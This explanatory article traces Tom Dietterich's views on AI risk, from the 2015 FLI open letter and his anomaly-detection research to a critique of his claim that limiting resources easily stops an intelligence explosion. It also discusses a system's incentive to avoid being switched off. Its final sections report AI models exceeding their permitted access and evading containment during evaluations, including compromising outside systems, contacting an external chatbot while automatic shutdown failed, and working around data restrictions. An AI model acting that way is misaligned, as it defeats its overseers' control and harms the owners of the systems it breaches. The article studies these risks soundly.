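# Tom Dietterich on AI risk, from the 2015 open letter to his criticism of extinction warnings

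## What did Tom Dietterich sign in 2015, and what research followed?

Thomas G. Dietterich is a computer scientist at Oregon State University and one of the founders of machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from data. Since the mid-2010s he has also taken part in the debate over whether AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. In January 2015 he signed an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". In 2023 he criticised two widely signed public warnings about AI.

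Dietterich received his doctorate from Stanford in 1984 and joined Oregon State the following year. He edited the journal *Machine Learning* from 1992 to 1998 and helped found a free rival, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, in 2000. When the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence gave him its Award for Research Excellence in 2024, Oregon State University noted that only 23 people had received it before him. Much of his applied work concerns ecology, including wildfires, invasive species and bird migration. He also served on the writing group of the international scientific report on AI safety for the UK government. He chairs the computing section of arXiv, the repository where researchers post papers before publication. Futurism's *Check Your Work* (2026) reported that he announced in May 2026 that arXiv would ban authors for up to a year over unchecked AI-generated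 text.

Dietterich was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's scientific society, from 2014 to 2016. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit founded in 2014, published the letter. Its president is the physicist Max Tegmark, and its founders include the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. CIO's news report on the letter, *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly*, described FLI as a volunteer-run organisation working to mitigate existential risks to humanity.

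### The letter and its research agenda

FLI announced the letter on 11 January 2015. On the same day, CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, reported just over 70 signatories and put Dietterich's name near the top. So he was among the first to sign, and thousands signed later. FLI's own site lists him second, after the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and notes his AAAI presidency.

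The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is short and mild. Its signatories observe that AI is progressing steadily, hope that it may help to end disease and poverty, and recommend more research on avoiding "potential pitfalls". They state their aim plainly: "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They do not mention extinction or superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task), or ask anyone to stop or slow AI development.

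*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), the document accompanying the letter, sets out the details in two lists. The short-term list covers unemployment and inequality, legal liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy, and four problems in computer science. Verification means proving that a system meets its formal specification, and validity means making sure that the specification was the right one. The paper gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which can comply by endlessly dumping its dirt on the floor and collecting it again. Security concerns deliberate attack, and control concerns whether people can still correct a system once it is running.

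The long-term list covers the same four problems for systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Its questions include how to verify a program that rewrites itself and whether engineers could build a sealed "container" for an AI whose behaviour they do not trust. A system that picks whatever actions best complete its task has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot complete the task while it is off. Russell and colleagues wanted research on designs without that tendency.

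The word "extinction" doesn't appear in this document either. The closest passage is from a Stanford study, on whether superintelligences acting against human wishes could arise and "threaten humanity". It comes just after a quotation from a panel that the AAAI convened in 2008–09. The panellists reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, the process in which each generation of AI systems designs a better one and ability grows rapidly. They still thought more research was worthwhile.

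A person who shared that scepticism could still sign the letter. The short-term list requires no opinion about superintelligence, since cars and trading programs are reason enough to want software that behaves as intended. Russell and colleagues defend the long-term list by comparing it to home insurance, which people buy without expecting their house to burn down, because the chance is non-negligible and the premium is modest. They also warn against confident denials, citing the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who called nuclear energy "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived the chain reaction.

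The insurance argument is reasonable, but it supports only a modest research budget. It doesn't help decide how large the danger is, or whether anyone should hold back from building more capable systems. Dietterich's signature is therefore good evidence that he wanted the research, but not of how likely he thought catastrophe was (he had doubts about the extinction scenarios at the time). He knew about the long-term material when he signed, since Russell and colleagues thank him for feedback on the first version. CIO associated the letter with loss of control by running its story under a line about AI "developing beyond human control", a phrase that the letter does not contain.

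### The grant

Elon Musk, who had already signed the letter, pledged $10 million for research. He said in the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *$11M AI safety research program launched* that he did so because so many leading AI researchers had called safety important. FLI chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million, though a later FLI page lists the first round at $6.5 million. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, added to Musk's money. The projects ranged as widely as the agenda. An Oxford–Cambridge policy centre under the philosopher Nick Bostrom was to get $1.5 million, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute received money to study how to align superintelligent systems with human values. Other teams worked on the economics of automation or on programs that explain their decisions. A new *Terminator* film was opening that week, and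 Tegmark told the press that the danger of the Terminator scenario was that "it distracts from the real issues posed by future AI".

Dietterich's share was $200,000, about the average award, for a project called "Robust and Transparent Artificial Intelligence Via Anomaly Detection and Explanation". "Robust" here means that an AI system behaves acceptably despite errors, attacks and situations its designers did not foresee. Anomaly detection methods let a system recognise when an input is unlike its training data.

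### A leaf among the insects

Dietterich encountered the problem while working on freshwater insects. Biologists judge the health of a stream by counting the insects in it, and an expert has to identify each specimen. His team trained a vision program to identify 54 groups of stoneflies, caddisflies and mayflies, and it did well on test images from those groups. Dietterich (2017) recounts in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* that the team then considered real samples. A net dragged through a stream also brings up leaves, twigs, worms and other species of insect.

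Training of the usual kind divides the space of all possible images into 54 regions, with nothing left over. A picture of a leaf has to fall in one of them, so the program reports an insect. In a neural network the same defect is visible in the arithmetic. The network computes a score s for each class and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(class k) = exp(s_k) / [exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_54)]

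These add up to 1 across the 54 insects, whatever the camera saw. There is no share left for "none of these".

Dietterich's group tried having the program decline to answer whenever its top probability was low, which would screen out a leaf if the program spread its probability thinly. At the setting where the two kinds of mistake were equally common, the program rejected more than 20 percent of the familiar insects as novel and accepted more than 20 percent of the novel objects as familiar. More data does not necessarily help. *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich* (Kumar, 2016) includes a progress report on the grant, in which the team found that a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) became very confident, as its training set grew, that objects from new classes belonged to old ones. A neural network trained on everyday photographs did much the same with sprites from the computer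 game *NetHack*.

As a remedy, Dietterich proposed putting a second program in front of the classifier. It gives each input x an anomaly score A(x), which is high when x looks unlike the training examples. If A(x) exceeds a threshold τ, the system withholds its answer and can pass the case to a person. Otherwise the classifier answers as usual. In the leaf example, a biologist looks at the picture, so the leaf isn't counted as a mayfly.

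How well this works depends on the quality of the score and the choice of the threshold τ. In an early test, the group trained a detector on images of the letters A and B and then showed it the rest of the alphabet. To miss fewer than 5 percent of the new letters, it had to reject half of the genuine As and Bs, which would leave the biologist with much of the original work. The threshold is also hard to set because nobody has a labelled collection of everything the system has never seen.

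In an interview on the same FLI page, Dietterich described a way round this that his team presented in 2018. It needs a collection of unlabelled real-world inputs and an estimate of what fraction of them are novel. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 percent of the inputs are novel, that 14 percent of all the inputs score above τ, and that 5 percent of known objects do. Known objects make up 90 percent of the inputs, so they account for 4.5 of the 14 percentage points. The other 9.5 must come from novel objects, which means the detector is catching 95 percent of them. If that is too few, the engineer lowers τ. With enough data, the team could guarantee, with high probability, catching 99 percent of novel objects, provided the estimated fraction was not too low. The guarantee does not limit false alarms.

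### Unknown unknowns

In his AAAI presidential address in February 2016, Dietterich placed the leaf problem within the history of AI. He said that until the early 1980s, researchers worked on "known knowns" such as chess, where the program has a complete description of its world. They then moved on to "known unknowns" such as medical diagnosis, where the patient's disease is uncertain but the program has a list of diseases and a probability for each. He believed that AI had now entered a third period, that of "unknown unknowns", in which a system has to cope with things its model leaves out.

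Dietterich gives two reasons why every AI system will act on an incomplete model of the world. First, nobody can list every condition for even a simple action to succeed. A car with fuel and a charged battery, for example, won't start if there is a potato in the tailpipe. Second, a bigger model needs more data, because the error of a learned model rises with its complexity and falls with the size of the training set. He thought this mattered because companies and governments were moving AI into cars, surgery, stock trading, power grids and weapons, where a mistake can kill people or do enormous financial damage even if the system is not superintelligent.

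Anomaly detection was one of eight approaches he surveyed, and the one he pursued with Dan Hendrycks, then at Berkeley. Hendrycks later led the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind one of the 2023 warnings that Dietterich criticised. In 2018 the two men were on the same technical problem. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, start from the observation that neural networks tend to give high-confidence answers on anomalous inputs, and they train the habit out directly. Alongside its normal examples the network sees a large, varied set of irrelevant images, and a second term in the training objective penalises it for favouring any class on those:

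loss = −log f_y(x) + λ · H(U; f(x′))

Here x is a normal example with correct label y, and x′ is an outlier. The term H measures how far the network's output on x′ is from U, an even spread over all classes, and λ sets how much that counts. The network therefore learns to spread its predictions more evenly when an input is unfamiliar. To a large extent, it also did this for kinds of outlier that were absent from training. With a threshold that caught 95 percent of anomalies, a network trained on ten classes of small photographs raised false alarms on 34.9 percent of normal images before the extra training and 9.5 percent after it. With a hundred classes, the rate fell less, from 62.7 to 38.5 percent. The outliers used in training had to be real and diverse. When the team used images distorted with noise, the network memorised the noise and got no better at detecting other kinds of outlier.

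In August 2024, after the grant had ended, Dietterich (2024) reported in *AI in Open Worlds* that novelty detection with deep networks was still incomplete, although large models trained on broad data had greatly improved the features that detectors use. The isolation forest, which his FLI project had judged the best available detector, did no better than guessing when a student applied it to a deep network's internal features. Methods that use the network's highest class score did better because they detect "the absence of familiarity". This also limits them, since they don't detect novelty itself and would still accept an elephant with wings as an elephant.

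### The people around the machine

In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), Dietterich draws on studies of organisations that run dangerous technology with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers, nuclear plants and power grids. People in these organisations assume there are failures they have not yet seen. They study near misses, distrust simple explanations, practise improvising, and let anyone halt operations. Dietterich wanted AI systems to support the same habits by watching for anomalies in their own behaviour, in their surroundings and in the human team.

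He also argued from this research that nobody should deploy AI where the organisation around it has no way to be reliable. Police in South Wales had used face recognition at 15 public events and found 234 people with outstanding warrants, but the system also raised 2,451 false alarms, so about nine alarms in ten were wrong. That error rate is tolerable in a control room where officers check each match, but not for an officer with a body camera facing someone who may be armed. His last proposal, which is more debatable, is to have the AI monitor its human colleagues for overconfidence and complacency and give it the power to stop operations when it finds them. He does not discuss what happens when that monitoring produces false alarms.

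He had gone further on weapons in the presidential address. He said armies should not field autonomous weapons until someone could give strong guarantees for the robot and its human commanders together, and he thought a treaty banning such weapons would be safer for humanity.

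## What did he think about extinction risk when he signed?

Dietterich doubted the extinction scenarios before he signed the 2015 open letter, and he repeated those doubts in print about two weeks after FLI announced it. He did not rule the scenarios out, though, and he kept asking for more research on AI safety. He doesn't seem to have put a number on the danger, so it's hard to tell how small he thought it was.

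### The panel and the GiveWell interview

Dietterich's involvement with the question goes back to 2008, when the AAAI's president convened a panel on the long-term future of AI, chaired by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research and Bart Selman of Cornell. The AAAI lists him among the panel's 25 members and among those who met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009. IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), a programme entry for the field's main international conference, lists him as one of six members due to present the panel's work there that July.

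Russell and colleagues quoted this panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion in the letter's research agenda. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported that the panellists were also sceptical about large-scale loss of control. One of the panel's groups wanted to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and to turn attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". But the panellists saw value in research on verifying how complex systems behave, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that technical work could show how likely one was. Horvitz and Selman don't attribute any of these views to individuals, so the panel's scepticism is only indirect evidence that Dietterich was sceptical.

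Dietterich gave his own opinion in April 2014, when Alexander Berger of the charity evaluator GiveWell interviewed him about AI safety. GiveWell summarized the interview in its own words in *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014). According to the summary, he saw no evidence that a chain reaction of self-improvement was likely, although many writers on AI took it as a premise. He did not rule it out entirely.

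His reason was that most learning systems of the time could not run indefinitely, because they had no good way of forgetting and eventually ran out of memory. Dietterich had worked on CALO, a software assistant funded in the 2000s by DARPA, the US military's research agency. It could run for about a week before it filled its disks. Several CALO researchers later developed Siri, which GiveWell gives as an example of a system that clearly poses no danger of runaway growth.

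This is a good reason to think that the systems of 2014 were not close to runaway self-improvement, but a weaker reason to think that later systems could not achieve it. Dietterich himself said that hardly anyone was working on machine forgetting, so the lack of a solution did not show that the problem was especially hard. An intelligence explosion is also usually described as a system designing a better successor, which need not inherit everything its predecessor stored.

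He was more worried about crime. Malware that mutates intelligently had not yet appeared, but he thought it feasible, and he expected the people who released it not to care how far the damage spread. Such programs might imitate customers on banking websites. Bots might spread false stories through social networks to cause panic or move share prices, and he thought these campaigns could be very effective. He said automated insider trading might already be happening. He also discussed autonomous weapons, but was unsure that inspectors could detect violations of a ban, though he favoured a treaty in 2016.

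Much of the interview concerned what a funder could do. Dietterich compared AI researchers to the developers of jet propulsion, who had no special insight into whether their engines would go into record-breaking cars or bombers. He wanted a foundation to pay for meetings of computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and economists, and suggested that the AAAI organise them. He thought research grants would draw academics to safety questions at a time when funding agencies cared more about making AI systems more capable. He hoped to interest the National Science Foundation in the long run. He called the 2008–09 panel's meeting interesting but said it had produced few concrete results and that these questions needed much more investigation.

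FLI's letter and grants programme therefore offered roughly what he had asked for eight months earlier. He was already working on ways for a machine to recognise situations too complex for it to handle ("competence modeling"), which is close to the project FLI later funded. He could sign without changing his mind about an intelligence explosion.

Opinion among AI researchers was changing, though. In his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency and had found the warnings from outside the field too alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work. *The Future of AI* (2015), the Future of Life Institute's participant list for a conference in Puerto Rico on 2–5 January 2015, includes Dietterich alongside Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*,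 and researchers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Dietterich could therefore have heard the case for worrying about extinction just before the letter came out.

### The January article

On 26 January, fifteen days after FLI announced the letter, the Computing Community Consortium's blog published the opening of *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an article by Dietterich and Horvitz (2015). They begin with everyday uses of AI, such as route planning, translation and helping doctors spot patients at risk. They then turn to the fear that "superintelligent" systems might threaten human survival, and remark that new technologies naturally produce new anxieties.

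Further on, they state that doomsday scenarios about AI belong "more in the realm of science fiction than science fact", but they add that a great deal of work remains on the risks of relying on AI. They name three important risks: programming errors, cyberattacks and the "Sorcerer's Apprentice".

The last of these takes its name from the tale of an apprentice who enchants a broom to carry water and then cannot stop it. In their version, a passenger tells a self-driving car to "get us to the airport as quickly as possible!", and the car drives at 300 mph and runs over pedestrians. The car has followed the instruction, since driving that fast shortens the trip. The passenger also wanted to arrive alive and not kill anyone, but took that for granted and didn't say so.

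Dietterich and Horvitz treat out-of-control superintelligence as the same kind of failure, in which people have instructed the machine badly. They propose the same remedy, which is for an AI system to work out what people intend, check whether most people would find the requested behaviour "normal" or "reasonable", and stop to ask when it is unsure.

### The dispute on LessWrong

The article annoyed at least one reader of LessWrong, a forum long interested in the dangers of superintelligence. The reader posted extracts and complained that the article played down existential risk. The post's title has since been replaced with "(misleading title removed)".

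The poster objected that the authors called bad instructions "not a new problem", yet their solution required a machine with enough common sense to tell when it had misunderstood something, which nobody in 2015 could build. More importantly, the poster wrote, the authors did not engage with the idea that superintelligence makes control a different kind of problem, not just a harder one.

The car shows why that might be so. An engineer who sees it speeding can stop it, correct the instruction and try again, because the car does not plan around what the engineer will do. A superintelligent system with a badly stated goal might foresee the correction and prevent it, for the same reason that it would avoid being switched off. Asking for directions and staying open to feedback are useful in a machine that still accepts feedback, but the objection is about a machine that no longer does. More careful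 wording of instructions helps only if the wording is right before the machine stops accepting corrections.

A commenter called jsteinhardt replied that the post misrepresented the article. The extract stopped mid-paragraph, after the science-fiction sentence, and so left out the authors' call for greater efforts on all three risks. It also left out the next paragraph, where they ask governments and philanthropists to fund the research and insist that nobody put AI in control of dangerous systems without "a high degree of assurance" that it will behave safely. The poster answered that the authors had written the sentence about science fiction, but agreed to add the missing text and change the post's title.

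Another commenter pointed out that Dietterich and Horvitz were the second and third signatories listed on FLI's letter. The commenter read the article as an attempt to calm the public about the Terminator while asking for more safety research. The poster replied that the field did not have the problem under control, and that no one in mainstream academic AI was working on how to control a superintelligence. The commenter said that "under control" meant only that people were working on it. The commenter added that the letter already included one of MIRI's open problems, which MIRI's Nate Soares had presented at an AAAI workshop that Dietterich attended.

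Jsteinhardt was right about the quotation. A reader who saw only the shortened extract would have thought that two people who wanted more safety research were dismissing the subject. But the restored lines do not answer the poster's main objection, because they are about the three listed risks and the need for assurance. The demand for assurance would apply to a superintelligence too, if people kept to it, but it includes no method for getting that assurance from a system more capable than its testers.

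The poster also guessed that the authors privately thought superintelligence would never arrive. That overstated Dietterich's doubts, since he had told GiveWell the previous spring that he could not rule out runaway improvement. A later commenter came closer to the real disagreement, suggesting that superintelligence is dangerous mainly if it arrives quickly, and that its quick arrival is the most questionable step in the argument. Someone replied that the article did not make this argument explicitly.

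Press coverage further blurred the difference between Dietterich's and Horvitz's positions. The Irish Times' *Microsoft research chief says AI ‘will not end human race’* reported a video interview in which Horvitz said he did not expect people to lose control of certain kinds of intelligences. The story does not mention Dietterich, so its headline is not evidence of what he thought.

### Welcoming Musk's money

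In an Oregon State press release of 24 March, *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy*, Stauth (2015) reported that Dietterich considered self-aware machines trying to exterminate humanity more science fiction than scientific fact. This is Stauth's paraphrase, but it closely matches the January article. Dietterich also welcomed Musk's $10 million for FLI and said that the risks of AI were getting "some long-overdue attention" after years of discussion in small academic circles.

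Dietterich said of the AI in cars, rescue robots and weapons, "The biggest risk is that those algorithms may not always work." He said that a computer that beats people at chess can still make a wrong move, and that being powerful does not give a computer "superpowers". He suggested spending some of the first money on defending against people who use AI to attack other computer systems. Musk, the donor, had called AI humanity's biggest existential threat, so Dietterich was not just telling him what he wanted to hear.

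The scenario Dietterich rejected in the release is easy to reject. As his own example of the car shows, a machine can do great harm by pursuing a badly chosen goal without being self-aware or hating anyone. He rejected the same kind of scenario in September at a DARPA conference in St. Louis. Pellerin (2015), in *DARPA Tech Forum Previews National Security Future*, reported that Dietterich traced the fears of Stephen Hawking and Musk to misconceptions, including the idea that computers will one day become self-aware and turn on people, as in *The Terminator*. Some of the public certainly believed that, but Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on it.

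In the same talk, he said the danger lay in autonomy, meaning what people allow a system to do without them, rather than in intelligence. Search engines and personal assistants were already "much smarter than us" in some respects, he said, and nobody had lost control of them. He said an AI system would become fully autonomous only if people designed it that way and gave it money, electrical power or materials. Although he thought the popular fears were mistaken, he proposed a fairly strict rule, quoted in FedScoop's *Why AI’s future is risky (but not scary)* (2015): "We should never create fully autonomous systems." Where a system has to act faster than people can, as in trading or cyberdefence, he wanted people to be able to shut it down.

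### What changed by October

*Rise of Concerns about AI* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015), a revised version of the January article, appeared in the October issue of *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the main professional society for computing. It no longer says that doomsday scenarios belong to science fiction. In the car example, the car now drives at 125 mph and puts pedestrians at risk instead of running them over. The article still mentions superintelligence alongside this example, remarking that many of the scenarios about it are "variations on this theme".

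The three risks have become five:

- **Bugs.** Ordinary software errors have already killed people, and a system that learns from data is harder to check than one that somebody wrote line by line. Besides the testing that autopilot software goes through, the authors suggest a second process that watches the system's actions, compares them with the designer's intentions and steps in when they diverge.
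- **Cyberattacks.** AI gives attackers new targets. They can tamper with the training data, or with the preferences a system uses to weigh one outcome against another, and so change its behaviour.
- **The Sorcerer's Apprentice.** The system does what someone literally asked for and not what they meant, as with the car.
- **Shared autonomy.** Control has to pass quickly between a person and a machine. A pilot who takes over from an autopilot without having watched closely may not understand what the aircraft is doing, and may make things worse. The authors cite China Airlines Flight 006 as an example.
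- **Socioeconomic effects.** Automation may be part of the reason that median wages have lagged behind output per head. The authors want economists and policymakers to work on how jobs and wealth are distributed.

The fourth item was not a new concern. The January article discussed pilots and autopilots, though it didn't count them as a separate risk. In February, Dietterich named bugs, cyberattacks and user interfaces as the three biggest dangers, in a remark reprinted in Oregon State University's *EECS's Tom Dietterich at the Forefront of AI Dialog* (2015). Jobs and wealth were new to the list, although he had told GiveWell in 2014 that the labour market needed more research.

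The larger change concerns the long term. Dietterich and Horvitz now write that computer scientists must keep investigating every way people might lose control of AI, even if the risks seem "very small and far in the future". The "even if" leaves it slightly unclear whether they think the risks are that small and distant, though the rest of the article suggests they do. They ask for deeper study of whether superintelligence or anything else could lead to "even temporary losses of control". If the study finds a significant risk, they want researchers to develop and adopt safety practices against it.

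They also describe how a disaster could happen without superintelligence. An autonomous system might get access to large weapons, a major part of the financial markets, or machines that synthesise biologically active molecules. Such a system could be especially dangerous without careful oversight, and it "would not need to be particularly intelligent". The September talk raised the same worry about autonomy, but there the example was a car, with much lower stakes.

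They doubt that there will be an intelligence explosion. They write that the idea conflicts with what computer scientists know about the limits of learning and reasoning, but concede that nobody has studied it formally and that systems that redesign themselves might make "significant jumps" in ability. This provides part of the argument that the LessWrong commenters had found missing, because it is a reason to doubt that superintelligence would arrive suddenly, but it does not show that people could control a superintelligence once it arrived.

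There is no good evidence that the October version was a retreat under criticism. Linn presented the article for Microsoft Research in *Artificial intelligence is raising concerns* and gave no reason for the revisions. Because the article has two authors, readers also can't tell from the text alone who wanted the science-fiction sentence removed.

Dietterich's own remarks that autumn were no softer than before. In a video that Communications of the ACM released with the article, he called the short-term fears about AI "definitely justified" and asked whether a small fraction of the population would control the systems and take all the profits. He considered Hollywood's Frankenstein story, in which people create something they cannot control, far from everyday experience with Siri. He saw no reason to expect intelligence to take off suddenly past some threshold. He also thought people had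 misapplied the metaphor of a nuclear chain reaction, as if researchers could set one off by piling up enough "smartonium".

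## Does his 2015 argument about preventing an intelligence explosion hold?

Dietterich (2015) gave his fullest reasons for rejecting the chain-reaction metaphor in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, an essay answering the website Edge's annual question, "What do you think about machines that think?" He argued that connecting AI programs to one another will not set off an explosion by accident. Somebody would have to build a very specific kind of system, and people could prevent the explosion by limiting the resources that system passes on. His account of what an explosion needs has held up fairly well since then, but his claim that the dangerous part is easy to block has not.

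Dietterich was answering an argument that the statistician I. J. Good made in 1965, in a passage quoted in MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*. Good argued that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine surpassed people at every intellectual activity, because designing machines is one of those activities. Dietterich asked what that design work would involve.

### The four steps

He listed four things that a system would have to do, over and over:

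1. Run experiments on the world, because otherwise it cannot learn anything that people do not already know.
2. Discover "simplifying structures", regularities that let it avoid calculations too long to finish.
3. Use those discoveries to design and build new algorithms and computing devices.
4. Give the new devices autonomy and resources, so that they can repeat the process and produce more powerful "offspring".

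Dietterich thought AI systems could already experiment and design, because some "automated scientists" existed and programs had designed algorithms. He knew of no system that had given autonomy and resources to anything it had designed, and he thought only this step could start a chain reaction.

Dietterich looked for a place to break the loop. He doubted that the useful shortcuts would run out, since few engineers or computer scientists would say that their research had reached its limits. Governments might regulate automated design, as some people had proposed for synthetic biology, but nobody had adopted such rules in that field and they would be hard to enforce. The remaining option was to limit the resources a system receives. He said the worry that a "devious" system could talk people into giving it more makes great science fiction, but that "in practice it is easy to limit the resources"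 a new system may use, as engineers do every day when they test new devices.

### The argument from computational complexity

Dietterich saw a real obstacle in the second step. He wrote that most interesting reasoning problems are NP-hard. Roughly, this means that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

To find the shortest round trip for a van visiting 10 towns, a computer can check all 181,440 possible routes almost instantly. With 20 towns, a computer checking a billion routes a second would need about two years, and with 30 towns about 140 trillion years. Faster exact methods exist, but in the worst case their running time still grows exponentially. If each extra town doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more towns in the same time.

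So an explosion that depended only on faster hardware would soon become very slow on problems like this. Each generation of machines would have to find new structure in its problems, and Dietterich concluded that an explosion will not happen unless such discoveries continue.

The argument is weak because NP-hardness concerns the worst case and, for the van, finding the shortest route. If driving directly between two towns is never longer than a detour, a method from 1976 quickly finds a route at most 50 percent longer than the shortest, and practical programs usually do much better. A machine that designs its successor needs only a design better than its own, not the best possible one. Human engineers have improved computer chips for decades despite facing the same hard problems. One of Dietterich's examples of an NP-hard problem was working out the structure of molecules. Google DeepMind's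 AlphaFold has since predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements, which doesn't contradict complexity theory.

Dietterich could fairly answer that AlphaFold works because proteins have structure that a program can learn, which is what he said progress requires. Some problems are also hard even to approximate. If the distances between towns can be arbitrary and NP-hard problems have no fast solution, no fast method can guarantee a route through all of them within any fixed multiple of the shortest. Computational complexity may well slow an intelligence explosion in places, but it sets no general limit at or near human ability.

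### Have the shortcuts run out?

They had not by 2025. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the computation needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Moore's law would have made hardware only 11 times more efficient over the same period.

More recently, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a common scale of ability and related each model's score to the computation that went into training it:

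C = k · log F + b

Here C is the score, F is the training computation, k measures how much the score rises with more computation, and b represents the quality of the algorithms and data. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, and the estimate of k was 0.168. The computation needed for a given score therefore fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six. This factor is a rough estimate because k comes from only three families of Meta's LLaMA models, and the plausible range runs from no improvement to 50-fold.

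These figures show that there was plenty of structure left to find, but they don't show that machines can find it alone, because human researchers found most of it. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, is better evidence on that point. It uses language models to propose programs and automatic tests to select among them. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best general method since 1969 had needed 49. It also cut the training time of Gemini, the model AlphaEvolve runs on, by about 1 percent. The system was therefore improving its own successor, but 1 percent is very little compared with a sixfold gain every year.

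Some people closer to the work expect much more. *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the views of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who expects recursive self-improvement within a few years on the basis of internal results. He also thinks developers have largely steered progress towards it. This is a forecast, but Pachocki is in a position to know how much AI research OpenAI's models already do.

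Experimenting has also turned out to be a smaller hurdle than Dietterich's examples of the Large Hadron Collider and engineers' prototypes suggest. A system can test an idea about machine learning by training a small model in a data centre and looking at the result. In machine learning, the one field where the loop would have to run, the first step needs no robots or particle accelerators. But it does need computing power, and people decide who gets that.

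Ho and colleagues built a test for sudden acceleration in AI progress and ran it on the historical data. The leading models had gained 0.35 points a year until April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards, 1.95 times as fast and just short of the doubling set as the test's threshold. The test gave false positives in 38 percent of simulated histories without acceleration. A single change of pace is also weak evidence that the loop has started, because in an explosion the pace would keep rising. The most likely explanation for the change is the arrival, at around that time, of models that reason at length before answering.

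### What a cap on hardware would do

Capping hardware alone does not cap ability. If a developer gets no more hardware but algorithms keep improving sixfold a year, the same machines will do the work of six times as many after one year, 36 times as many after two, and 216 times as many after three.

Multiplying computation by 216 raises the score by 0.168 × log 216, or about 0.9 points. Three years under the cap would therefore still bring most of the 1.05-point improvement from GPT-4 (1.60) to GPT-5 (2.65). The overall trend of 0.55 points a year would bring 1.65 points over the same three years, so on these numbers the cap slows progress by a little under half.

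The calculation could be far off. Across the range that Ho and colleagues give, the multiple after three years runs from 1 to 125,000. More importantly, developers achieved the sixfold rate while the computing power available for research was growing quickly. Researchers use that power to test ideas, and the value of some ideas becomes clear only in large training runs. A cap might therefore slow the rate, which would make the cap more effective than the example suggests.

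Dietterich wanted to limit what an automated designer can give to the devices it designs, which is narrower than freezing a whole company's hardware. But a fixed allowance has the same problem, because the same allowance gives a system more ability every year. He considered designing better algorithms harmless without the grant of autonomy, but better algorithms also weaken any limit that people place on that grant. Somebody would have to keep tightening the allowance or define it by what the new system can do.

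### How much autonomy do AI systems have now?

People now deliberately give AI systems a good deal of autonomy. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, covers three stages: research, internal use, and release. According to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model in internal use can reach the internet, the staff's Slack messages, and OpenAI's source code and infrastructure. OpenAI considers this a major change in risk. In training, models take large numbers of actions that no person reviews individually. The company also had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

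Developers have also struggled to enforce the limits they do set. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target it. The engineers had reduced some safeguards for the test, but OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* states that the models moved beyond the intended boundaries "despite existing controls". In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety.

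On 20 September a research model in a restricted training environment contacted a chatbot outside it. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

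Anthropic had similar trouble. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left an evaluation connected to the internet, and that several models gained unauthorised access to real systems. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases, including Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have and working around restrictions on access to data. The company judged the real-world impact minimal, but it cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

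These incidents count heavily against the word "easy". Dietterich compared the task to engineers testing a new device, but a device such as an amplifier does not look for a second power supply. He considered persuasion as the way round a limit, but the models did not need to persuade anybody. In some cases they found gaps in the restrictions, and in Anthropic's July case people had left the connection open by mistake.

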